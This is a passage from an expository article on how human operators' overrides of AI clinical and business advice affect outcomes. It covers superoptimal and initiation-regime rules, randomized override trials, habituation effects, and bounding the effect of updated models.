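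The superoptimal rule does not beat both the operator and the record-only rule in either of these versions, but it can when the patients are more varied. Suppose that overrides are informed for half of a clinic's patients and random for the other half, and that a patient's record shows which half they belong to. Letting all overrides stand gives an average of 0.66, and enforcing all the advice gives 0.65. The superoptimal rule lets overrides stand only in the first half and gives 0.67.

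The operators in the last column might be giving the treatment only to the patients who look sickest, who happen to be the ones it harms. The best policy is then to do the opposite of what the operators intend, at 0.70. *Blessing from Human-AI Interaction* (2022), which develops a similar rule for reinforcement learning, includes a toy example in which the operator's choice agrees with a hidden factor with some fixed probability. The choice reveals the factor completely if that probability is one or zero, so even an operator who is always wrong provides full information.

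Stensrud and colleagues treat such a reversal as both a policy and a reason to investigate current practice. In their example, nineteenth-century doctors sent women to elite teaching hospitals when they expected complications, and the physician Ignaz Semmelweis noticed that these women died of puerperal fever more often. The doctors at those hospitals often came straight from autopsies without washing their hands. Once someone finds a cause like this, removing it is the better remedy.

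For each patient, the software could instruct the operator to follow the AI, follow their own judgement, or do the opposite of what they intend. It could also display the recommended action for each possible intention, so that operators need not disclose theirs. But if an operator then overrides the superoptimal rule, its guarantee no longer holds.

### Learning the rule from a log

The log already shows how overridden patients do without treatment. The analyst also needs to know how they would do with it. If the followed value is known, say from a trial that randomized the treatment itself in the same population, simple subtraction gives the answer. Operators follow the advice for 80% of patients, who recover at a rate of 0.7625, so the remaining 20% must account for the rest of the 0.65:

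$$\frac{0.65 - 0.80 \times 0.7625}{0.20} = 0.20.$$

A log of operators' decisions and an ordinary treatment trial are enough for this purpose, even if the trial did not record what anyone intended to do.

An analyst who uses the wrong followed value will learn the wrong rule. The corrected estimator gives a followed value of 0.725, which would imply that overridden patients recover at a rate of 0.575 if treated. The resulting rule would enforce the treatment for the patients whom the treatment harms.

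A trial that randomizes only the display answers half of the question. Stensrud and colleagues show this with an old experiment in northern Sumatra that randomly selected which of 450 villages were offered vitamin A supplements for their young children. Nobody in the other villages could get the supplements, as in the hidden half of the running example. Among children who would take the supplement if offered it, survival rose by 0.0032. Among those who would not, the effect could be anywhere from −0.33 to 0.0069. The data therefore support giving the supplement to children who would take it, but don't settle whether to give it to the others.

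Stensrud and colleagues also applied their method to 13,011 deteriorating patients whom UK hospitals assessed for intensive care. The record was each patient's age, sex and organ failure score, and the instrument was whether the unit's bed occupancy was above or below the median.

| Way of deciding on prompt admission | Estimated seven-day survival | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' actual decisions | 0.86 | 0.85 to 0.86 |
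| Record only | 0.93 | 0.40 to 1.00 |
| Record and doctor's intention | 0.97 | 0.77 to 1.00 |
| Record, intention and bed occupancy | 0.98 | 0.77 to 1.00 |

The intervals are too wide to show that any of the rules would beat the doctors. Stensrud and colleagues warn that a rule learned from limited data can do worse than current practice, even if the true rule is guaranteed not to. The estimates also need an extra assumption about how the instrument works, and informed overrides can violate assumptions of this kind.

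Bed occupancy, in the last row of the table, is not evidence of how sick a patient is, but it affects what can be inferred from an admission. If doctors admit everyone on quiet days and only severe cases on busy ones, an admission on a busy day identifies a severe case. Displaying the AI's advice has the same effect in the running example, where going untreated reveals the sign only if the operator had seen the advice. If an analyst pooled all 600 untreated patients, treatment would appear to raise their recovery rate from 0.525 to 0.575, so the pooled rule would treat all of them, including the 100 who should not be treated. The analyst therefore has to record whether the operator had seen the advice when forming the intention.

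### Initiation regimes

When a case involves several decisions, asking operators for their intention every time is difficult in practice, because once software is making the decisions, they have little reason to say what they would have done, or even to think about it. *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes* (Laurendeau, Sarvet and Stensrud, 2026) proposes regimes that use intentions only while the operator is still in charge.

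An initiation regime follows the operator until it first reverses one of the operator's choices. From then on, the algorithm makes every decision, using the record and the operator's choices up to that point. The switch can come at a different stage for each patient, or never. The class includes leaving every decision to the operator. It also includes every record-only regime, since a regime can ignore the operator's intentions. The best initiation regime therefore does at least as well as the operator alone and at least as well as any record-only regime.

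The analyst finds the best regime by backward induction. At the last stage, the calculation is the same as for a single decision. At each earlier stage, the analyst compares the value of letting the operator's choice stand with the value of reversing it, given that a reversal makes the operator's judgement unavailable for the next decision. Suppose there are two visits with separate outcomes, and the recovery rate at the second will be 0.69 if the operator is still deciding and 0.65 if the algorithm has taken over. Even if reversing a choice at the first visit would raise the recovery rate there by 0.03, the best regime is to let the choice stand, because reversing it would lower the rate at the second visit by 0.04.

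Laurendeau and colleagues use an example of two decisions to prove that the gain can be real. Each decision involves a hidden factor that half the patients have, and operators treat 90% of patients with the factor and 10% of those without it. This is good practice at the first decision, where treatment adds 6 points for patients with the factor and subtracts 4 for the others. At the second decision, treatment instead subtracts 6 points for patients with the factor and adds 4 for the others.

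| Regime | Average total |
|---|---|
| Operators decide throughout | 11 |
| Best record-only regime | 12 |
| Operators decide first, then the best record-only rule | 13.5 |
| Best initiation regime | 15 |

The best initiation regime follows the operators at the first decision and does the opposite of what they intend at the second.

Learning such a regime takes more data than learning a rule for one decision. A log plus a conventional trial is no longer enough, even when both come from the same population. The trial doesn't record what operators would have done, and the log has no patients for whom an algorithm took over after the operator's first decisions. Laurendeau and colleagues suggest a sequential entry trial to supply the missing data. At each stage, the design randomly assigns patients either to stay with the operator or to enter a trial that randomizes all further treatment. With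 two stages and no covariates, it has seven arms, compared with four in a conventional sequential trial. Besides randomization, it requires well-defined treatments and some chance of each treatment for every history.

Trials within cohorts already use a similar design, in which researchers follow a large group of patients under usual care and randomly offer some of them a treatment. Instrumental variables can replace the randomization, but only with further assumptions. If operators have no private information, an ordinary log is enough, but then the initiation regime is no better than the record-only one.

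A regime could also keep consulting the operator after the algorithm takes over. Its value is at least as high as that of a regime that stops consulting then, but the sequential entry trial does not identify that value. To do so, the trial would have to record operators' intended actions at every stage, even after reversing their earlier decisions.

### The back-pain case study

Laurendeau and colleagues illustrate the method with chronic lower back pain. Their model is the BEST trial, which assigned 630 patients at random to the drug duloxetine or to enhanced self-care, and three months later to exercise with manual therapy or to a form of psychological therapy. The trial did not record what physicians would have recommended, so the case study uses synthetic data, made up of 630 simulated trial patients and 1,000 simulated patients whose physicians chose for them. The outcome adds up a score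 after each decision, with higher scores meaning less pain. These are the averages for 20,000 new simulated patients, with regimes learned from the sequential entry design:

| Regime | Original simulation | Modified simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 9.80 | 8.64 |
| Best record-only regime | 9.88 | 10.55 |
| Best initiation regime | 10.10 | 11.23 |

In the original simulation, a hidden factor makes treatment more beneficial and also makes physicians more likely to give it. Physicians therefore do nearly as well as the record-only regime, and the initiation regime does slightly better than both. In the modified version, physicians use the hidden factor correctly at the first decision but in the wrong direction at the second, which leaves much more room for improvement.

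The results confirm that the method works when its assumptions hold and the analyst has the right models. They don't measure how much real physicians know, because that was set in the simulation's design. In another simulation, the hidden factor affected patients' outcomes but not how much they gained from treatment, and the initiation regime did no better than the record-only one (0.946 against 0.947). As with the corrected estimator, the result depends on whether operators know who will benefit.

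Some clinics already work in a similar way. Laurendeau and colleagues cite a 1998 trial of computer-assisted dosing of anticoagulants. For 79% of the patients in the computer-assisted arm, physicians chose the doses for the first three weeks, until the program had enough history for them to trust it. Patients in that arm had clotting closer to target than those receiving standard care. An initiation regime would hand dosing over to the program when each patient's data justified it, rather than at a fixed time.

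### Randomizing whether an override stands

The most direct way to learn what overrides are worth is to let chance decide whether they take effect.

1. The operator sees the advice and enters an intended action.
2. If the intention agrees with the advice, it goes ahead.
3. If the operator intends to override, the software randomly either lets the override stand or asks for the advice to be carried out.
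4. The organization records the advice, the intention, the action and the outcome.

*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same idea in general terms, as interrupting the decision-maker just before the action, treating the choice as an intention, and then randomizing the action taken. *Sequential Counterfactual Decision-Making Under Confounded Reward* (2022) gives the example of a computer in a steering wheel that senses which way the driver is turning and makes the final decision. The example assumes that the computer senses the choice accurately and that the road does not change in the meantime. In a clinic, the corresponding assumptions are that operators enter what they would really have done and that the delay doesn't affect the patient.

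This design gives the followed value without any assumption about private information, whereas randomizing the display could only bound that value. Suppose operators see advice for 800 patients and intend to override it for 160. Of the 640 patients whose operators agree with the advice, 488 recover. Of the 160 intended overrides, 80 are randomly selected to stand, and the advice is followed in the other 80. The recovery rate is 0.40 where the override stands and 0.20 where the advice is followed. The deployed value is then (488 + 160 × 0.40)/800 = 0.69, and the followed value is (488 + 160 × 0.20)/800 = 0.65.

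These numbers are also about the smallest that would do. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between recovery rates $r_1$ and $r_2$ at the usual 5% significance level, each arm needs roughly

$$n = \frac{7.85\,\{r_1(1-r_1) + r_2(1-r_2)\}}{(r_1-r_2)^2}$$

overrides. For rates of 0.40 and 0.20 this is 7.85 × 0.40/0.04, or about 80. At an override rate of 20%, the organization has to display advice in some 800 cases to collect 160 overrides. If operators override only 5% of the advice, it needs 3,200.

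Random overrides are harder to detect because the difference is smaller. With rates of 0.55 and 0.65, each arm needs about 370 overrides, which means 3,700 displayed cases. These figures are for a single kind of record. An organization that wants a separate answer for each kind needs about that many overrides for each one.

The online fashion retailer Zalando has run this experiment on prices. Its algorithm sets a price for each product, and managers can override it with a larger discount. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, report two trials that randomly blocked these overrides. To limit the commercial risk, the first included only the half of overrides that a forecast of profit margins ranked lowest, and the managers did not know about it. Blocking those overrides raised profit. The second covered the whole assortment in eight countries,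 and blocking every override had no significant effect on profit. But blocking those that the forecast ranked in the upper half reduced it. (An experiment at a car-parts retailer, *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (2020), also found that overrides lowered profit overall but raised it for one group of products, those in their growth stage.)

Zalando's forecast compares the algorithm's price with the manager's proposed one, so the company could use it to decide which overrides to allow. Like the superoptimal rule, such a rule would use both the record and the manager's intended price. Each trial lasted about two weeks, too short to measure longer-term effects of the prices.

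### Ethical limits

Enforcing bad advice is more serious in a clinic, where it can injure someone, than in retail, where a bad price loses money. In the running example, carrying out the advice for 80 patients whose operators wanted to override it would lead to about 16 fewer recoveries. Operators would also have to give a treatment they believe is harmful, and many would rightly refuse. Similarly, a court could hardly let a random draw overrule a judge's bail decision.

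Enforcing the advice less often reduces the harm but makes the trial slightly longer. If the software enforces it for one intended override in four, the trial needs about 188 overrides instead of 160, but only 47 patients receive a treatment their operator opposed, and the expected loss falls from 16 recoveries to about 9. The organization can also check the results as they come in and stop the trial early if enforcement is clearly doing harm.

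Operators should be able to exempt any case where they think the advice is dangerous. The trial then provides no data on the exempted cases. Suppose operators exempt half of their overrides, and cases in the other half recover at a rate of 0.20 when the advice is enforced. The followed value is then between 0.63 and 0.73. This range is half as wide as it would be without the trial, but it still includes the deployed value of 0.69. Exempted overrides are probably the best informed, so assuming that they resemble the rest would make the advice look better than it is.

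In a milder design, researchers ask a random subset of operators to get a second opinion before overriding. Nobody has to act against their judgement, but the comparison measures only the effect of overrides that operators abandon when asked, which may be the ones they were least sure of. Enforcement is easiest to justify where patients consent, either action is acceptable care, and there is real doubt about whether the overrides help. Reflexive dismissals of routine alerts may meet these conditions, but refusing a drug because of a known allergy does not.

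### Whether intentions stay informative

Even a well-run trial measures operators' intentions under trial conditions. Stensrud and colleagues acknowledge that operators may form different intentions once they know that a rule will use them. An operator who expects the software to decide may enter an answer without examining the patient. One who strongly wants a patient to go untreated may enter whatever answer makes that most likely.

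Either response can break the guarantee. Suppose the clinic in the running example learns from informed operators that overrides should stand, and the operators later become careless and override at random. Recovery then falls to 0.63, below the 0.65 that the clinic would get by ignoring the operators. A rule that reverses the operator's choice is even more fragile. Suppose operators have been mistakenly treating only patients with the sign. If they learn of the mistake and start treating only patients without it, the rule will reverse their now-correct decisions, and recovery will drop from 0.70 to 0.50.

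The problem is least serious when the rule follows the operator's intention, because operators then still decide what happens to the patient and have a strong reason to take care. Initiation regimes keep that incentive until the switch and don't require intentions after it. In a trial, enforcing the advice for only a small share of overrides has a similar effect, because operators know that their choice will usually be carried out. If operators have seen the results of an earlier study, Stensrud and colleagues suggest asking what they would have done without seeing those results, although few people can answer reliably. An organization can check for drift more directly by continuing to randomize a few overrides after the trial ends.

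## Reusing an estimate after the operators or the model change

In the running example, operators override 20% of the advice no matter how long they have used the AI. Real override rates depend on how the software presents the advice, how long operators have used the AI and what mistakes they have seen it make. An update to the AI can change all of these at once, so the old estimate of the deployed value may no longer apply.

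Presentation alone can change the override rate. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared four ways of presenting AI advice and found that presentation changed how often participants followed the advice, but not how well they told good advice from bad. Between two of the presentations, the rate of following correct advice rose from 67.8% to 77.4%, but the rate of overriding wrong advice fell from 43.8% to 35.4%.

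Operators' experience with an AI also affects how they respond to its advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) found that experts who received advice on every question engaged with it less and less, while experts whose AI sometimes abstained kept accepting it. The evidence for an effect of visible mistakes is weaker. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) found that people revised their beliefs on the next task in 10.7% of cases after an apparent AI mistake, compared with 22.0% otherwise, but most of that gap disappeared after adjusting for differences between people, rounds and recommendations.

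### Four effects of repeated use

Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 trials of algorithm assistance, from papers published between January 2023 and June 2026. Every trial included people who used the algorithm more than once, but only 51 examined whether its effect changed with use or lingered after its removal. Wang and Baiocchi define four effects at a given time, each a difference in average outcomes:

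- The **global effect** compares operators who have always seen the advice with operators who never have.
- The **immediate effect** compares operators seeing it for the first time with operators who never have.
- The **habituation effect** compares operators who have always seen it with those seeing it for the first time.
- The **skilling effect** compares operators who have just lost the advice with operators who never had it.

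The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. Suppose operators in the running example start with informed overrides. After some months, they might tire of the alerts and dismiss half of them unread, while handling the rest as before. Or they might come to trust the AI so much that they treat everyone.

| | First use | After fatigue | After over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
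| Advice overridden | 20% | 60% | 0% |
| Average effect among patients whose treatment changes | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.10 |
| Effect of displaying the advice | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Deployed value | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.65 |

The habituation effect is −0.07 with fatigue and −0.04 with over-reliance. In both cases the tool still helps, but less than at first. Wang and Baiocchi suggest interviews to find out why a benefit has shrunk. Here the override rate in the log strongly suggests the cause, because it moves in opposite directions in the two cases. An analyst can reuse the figure of 0.175 after fatigue, because fatigue changes only how many patients get the treatment, but not after over-reliance, because that changes which patients get it.

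A negative skilling effect would mean that operators had lost skill by relying on the AI. The effect would be positive if, for example, operators learned from the advice that the drug helps patients without the bedside sign and kept treating those patients after the advice stopped. Recovery would then be 0.70 instead of 0.55, a skilling effect of 0.15.

The global effect can also change for reasons unrelated to use of the AI, such as an influx of sicker patients. Comparing the first month with the sixth would mix these changes with habituation. Wang and Baiocchi therefore compare new and experienced users during the same period.

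### Randomizing cases or operators

When a coin flip for each patient decides whether to display the advice, every operator sees it about half the time, so the trial measures the effect on operators with half the exposure they would have in full deployment. Wang and Baiocchi calculate the resulting bias for three simple patterns of behaviour, in which every decision is either right or wrong.

Let $p$ be the share of cases with the advice displayed, $\mu$ the share of advice that is correct, and $b$ the strength of the response to past exposure. The last column assumes $p = 0.5$, $\mu = 0.8$ and $b = 0.2$.

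| With repeated use, operators | Long-run bias in the global effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agree with the AI more often (automation bias) | $-(1-p)(2\mu-1)\,b$ | −0.06 |
| Agree less often after seeing wrong advice (alert fatigue) | $+(1-p)(2\mu-1)(1-\mu)\,b$ | +0.012 |
| Agree more when it is right and less when it is wrong (calibration) | $-(1-p)\,b$ | −0.10 |

In this model, decisions improve as automation bias grows, because the AI is usually right and operators agree with good and bad advice alike. The trial captures only part of that improvement, so its estimate of the benefit of full deployment is too low. With fatigue, the estimate is too high. Displaying the advice in 90% of cases would cut each of these errors to a fifth of its size, but would leave few cases with the advice hidden for comparison.

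The Dane County bail trial randomized cases in this way. According to Wang and Baiocchi, an earlier analysis found no evidence that past displays affected the judge's later decisions, although the test may have been too weak to detect an effect.

Randomizing operators instead of cases, as Penda Health did in its study of AI Consult, avoids this bias. But if everyone with the tool starts at the same time, there will be no new users later to compare with experienced ones. Wang and Baiocchi's "stepped double wedge" design adds operators who start at different times and operators who lose the advice at different times.

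With two periods and 100 operators, their formula assigns about 31 operators never to see the advice, 25 to see it in both periods, 25 to see it only in the second and 18 to see it only in the first. In the second period, comparing the operators who have just started with those who never see the advice gives the immediate effect, and comparing those who have stopped with the same group gives the skilling effect. Comparing those who see it in both periods with those who have just started gives the habituation effect.

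The drawback is lower precision. Only 56 of the 100 operators contribute to the estimate of the global effect in the second period, and repeated decisions by the same operator carry less information than decisions by different people. Wang and Baiocchi simulated how many operators the design needs before its average error in estimating the global effect falls below that of case-by-case randomization:

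| Behaviour | $b = 0.05$ | $b = 0.10$ | $b = 0.20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing automation bias | 3,678 | 833 | 175 |
| Growing alert fatigue | Not reached | Not reached | 5,827 |
| Gradual calibration | 1,247 | 260 | Better at every size tested |

The median trial in their review had 89 decision-makers. A trial of that size will usually estimate the global effect more accurately by randomizing cases and accepting some bias, but it then needs a model of how behaviour changes to separate the other three effects. All these designs assume that operators don't influence each other. Where colleagues discuss the AI or compete for the same hospital beds, the organization may have to randomize whole sites.

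### Bounding the effect of an untested model

Wang and Baiocchi assume that the AI stays the same throughout the trial. But developers often update their models, and few organizations can run a new trial each time. *Just Trial Once* (Chen and Oberst, 2025) shows how to use an earlier trial to bound the effect of a new model, allowing for the model's influence to depend on how much users trust it. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues, 2026) extends the method by checking whether the new model's predictions would have been correct.

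They make three main assumptions:

1. **Correct predictions do no harm.** A person's outcome is at least as good with a correct prediction as it would have been with a wrong one.
2. **Trust follows performance.** Operators rely more on a model that performs better for a given kind of case. Its correct predictions therefore lead to outcomes at least as good as those from the same prediction by a worse model, and its wrong predictions to outcomes no better.
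3. **Some output is neutral.** For example, if the AI raises no alert, operators act as they would without it. The method works without this assumption, but the bounds may be wider.

Suppose a clinic is considering an AI that alerts officers to pneumonia. The clinic runs the model on the records of 1,000 past patients whose final diagnoses it knows. No AI was in use when those patients were treated.

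| Output of the new model | Patients | Recovery without an alert | Lowest possible with the model | Highest possible with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alert | 800 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Correct alert | 180 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1 |
| False alarm | 20 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
| All | 1,000 | 0.646 | 0.632 | 0.754 |

With data from before any AI was used, the lower limit cannot exceed the current recovery rate, so the clinic cannot show that the model would help. An earlier trial of a less reliable model can provide that evidence. Suppose the earlier model would have raised correct alerts for 100 of the 180 patients, and 60% of such patients in the trial recovered when officers saw its alerts. By the second assumption, patients like these would do at least as well with the new model, so the lower limit rises to 0.652, just above the current rate.

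This method bounds the deployed value, and it doesn't require a record of what operators did. Overrides affect the result only through outcomes.

The trial data can contradict the assumptions. The first assumption is false if, in cases where one tested model was right and another was wrong, outcomes were better on average with the wrong one. The second is false if, in cases where both models made the same correct prediction, outcomes were worse with the model that performs better on such cases. The third is false if outcomes differ between models that both gave the neutral output to cases with the same true label. Zhang and colleagues caution that passing these tests doesn't validate the assumptions. An average can hide harm to some people from correct predictions, and operators may respond differently to a future model.

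Zhang and colleagues tried the method on data from the Dane County trial, with simulated judges and outcomes. Outcomes ranged from 0 to 1.

| Data and new model | Width of the bounds | Width with the earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier trial; same risk score, lower threshold for alerts | 0.33 | 0.70 |
| Earlier trial; new risk score | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| No earlier AI; few alerts | 0.14 | 0.28 |
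| No earlier AI; many alerts | 0.45 | 0.80 |

The bounds contained the true value each time, but the simulated judges placed more trust in more precise models, as the method assumes. Even the narrowest bounds, at 0.12, are too wide to detect the gain a model update usually brings.

The method also needs a true label for every case, and the prediction must not affect that label. A diagnosis confirmed later meets both conditions. Bail is harder, because the label is missing for anyone who had to post bail. When Zhang and colleagues hid those labels in the third simulation, the width grew from 0.14 to 0.20. Treatment advice is harder still, because whether the advice was correct depends on what would have happened under the other treatment.

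### The best advice when operators may not follow it

A model update is also a chance to design advice that accounts for operators overriding it. In *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022) model an operator who follows the AI with a fixed probability at each step and otherwise follows current practice. They look for the advice that gives the best results when operators behave this way.

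Suppose that officers currently prescribe an old drug, and 60% of patients recover. The best possible plan is to start a new drug and reduce the dose at the second visit, which gives 70% recovery. But officers who are unused to the new drug and ignore the second piece of advice keep patients on the full dose, and only 10% of those patients recover. If officers follow the advice 80% of the time at each visit, regardless of the patient, average recovery is

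$$0.20 \times 0.60 + 0.80\,(0.80 \times 0.70 + 0.20 \times 0.10) = 0.584.$$

The advice would be excellent if officers always followed it, but at 80% adherence it does worse than current practice. The AI should recommend the old drug unless officers follow more than 83% of the advice. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that the loss from ignoring partial adherence can be arbitrarily large. In their model, advice designed for the actual adherence rate never does worse than current practice. If the rate is uncertain, planning for the lowest plausible rate gives the best guaranteed performance.

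The loss depends on what operators do when they ignore the AI. In a simulated drug-dosing problem, advice designed for full adherence lost up to 6.5% of the achievable result when operators who ignored it always gave a low dose, but almost nothing when they always gave a high dose. Partial adherence doesn't change the best advice when decisions don't affect one another, as in the running example.

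This model suits uninformed overrides. It implies that higher compliance always helps if the advice is adjusted to match, but this is not true for the informed overrides in the running example.

### Advice that leaves room for private information

McLaughlin and Spiess allow operators to use private information when they decide whether to comply. The AI can recommend acting, recommend not acting, or make no recommendation. The best recommendation for a given record depends on the average effect among the people whose treatment it would change, not among everyone with that record. The best advice can therefore differ from the best automated decision even when there is only one decision to make. In the variant of the running example where 60% of patients have the sign, the best automated decision is not to treat, but the best advice is to treat.

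McLaughlin and Spiess tested the idea in an online hiring game with 1,083 people. Each participant decided whether to hire 25 imaginary applicants, knowing only the role each applicant had applied for. The algorithm used only the applicant's personality type. All of the engineering applicants, 60% of the sales applicants and 40% of the communications applicants were good hires. A perfect reasoner using either the role or the personality type alone would be right 76% of the time.

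The "predictive" algorithm recommended hiring an applicant when at least half of all applicants with the same personality type were good. The "complementary" one left engineers out of this calculation, on the assumption that people would hire them anyway. The two gave different advice for only one of the five personality types. Two other versions gave no recommendation for some types.

| Algorithm | Correct decisions | Recommendations overridden |
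|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | |
| Predictive | 76.2% | 19.7% |
| Predictive, sometimes silent | 78.8% | 23.5% |
| Complementary, sometimes silent | 80.1% | 28.2% |
| Complementary | 81.6% | 25.6% |

The complementary advice led to the best decisions, even though people overrode it more often than the predictive advice. Based on the shares of good applicants, it would have been right 72% of the time if everyone had followed it exactly, compared with 76% for the predictive advice. A developer who chose between the two by accuracy alone, or by override rates, would have picked the one that led to worse decisions.

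The game favoured this approach because both its designers and its players knew exactly how role and personality determined who was a good hire. The results were also stronger among people who correctly answered every question about their algorithm. Of the 961 people who received recommendations, 376 got at least one question wrong, and the results among them were largely insignificant.

McLaughlin and Spiess also point out that the response to a recommendation may depend on the other advice the AI gives. A manager will take "hire" less seriously from an algorithm that recommends everyone. To predict how operators would respond to a new algorithm, an analyst must assume that they react to each recommendation as they did before. Under that assumption, an organization that has tested several algorithms by random assignment can combine them, using whichever gave the best outcomes for each kind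 of record.

### What to re-estimate after an update

Some parts of an old estimate depend on the patients, and others on how operators use the AI. The first kind lasts longer.

| Quantity | Reusable if | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of treating everyone with a given record | The patients and the treatment are the same | Run a new treatment trial or randomize whether overrides stand |
| Share of advice that operators follow | The advice, its display and the operators' experience are the same | Count again in the new log |
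| Effect among patients whose treatment the advice changes | Operators override for the same kinds of patients | Randomize the display again |
| Value of operators alone | Operators have neither learned from the AI nor come to depend on it | Keep a group that has never used it |
| Value of overrides | The AI has gained no information that only operators had | Randomize whether overrides stand |

The case in the last row can reverse a conclusion. Suppose that a new version of the AI in the running example can detect the bedside sign and recommends treatment only for patients without it. The followed value rises to 0.70. Overrides used to raise recovery by 0.04, but each one now lowers a patient's expected recovery by 0.20. If operators kept overriding 20% of the advice, recovery would be 0.66.

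The easiest first step after an update is to run the old and new versions on the same recent records and find the cases where their advice differs. The next step is to check whether operators still respond the same way to unchanged advice for the same kinds of patients. If they do, any change in the deployed value comes from the cases where the advice differs. If those are 10% of all cases, average recovery can rise or fall by at most 0.10, and a new trial needs to enrol only those patients.
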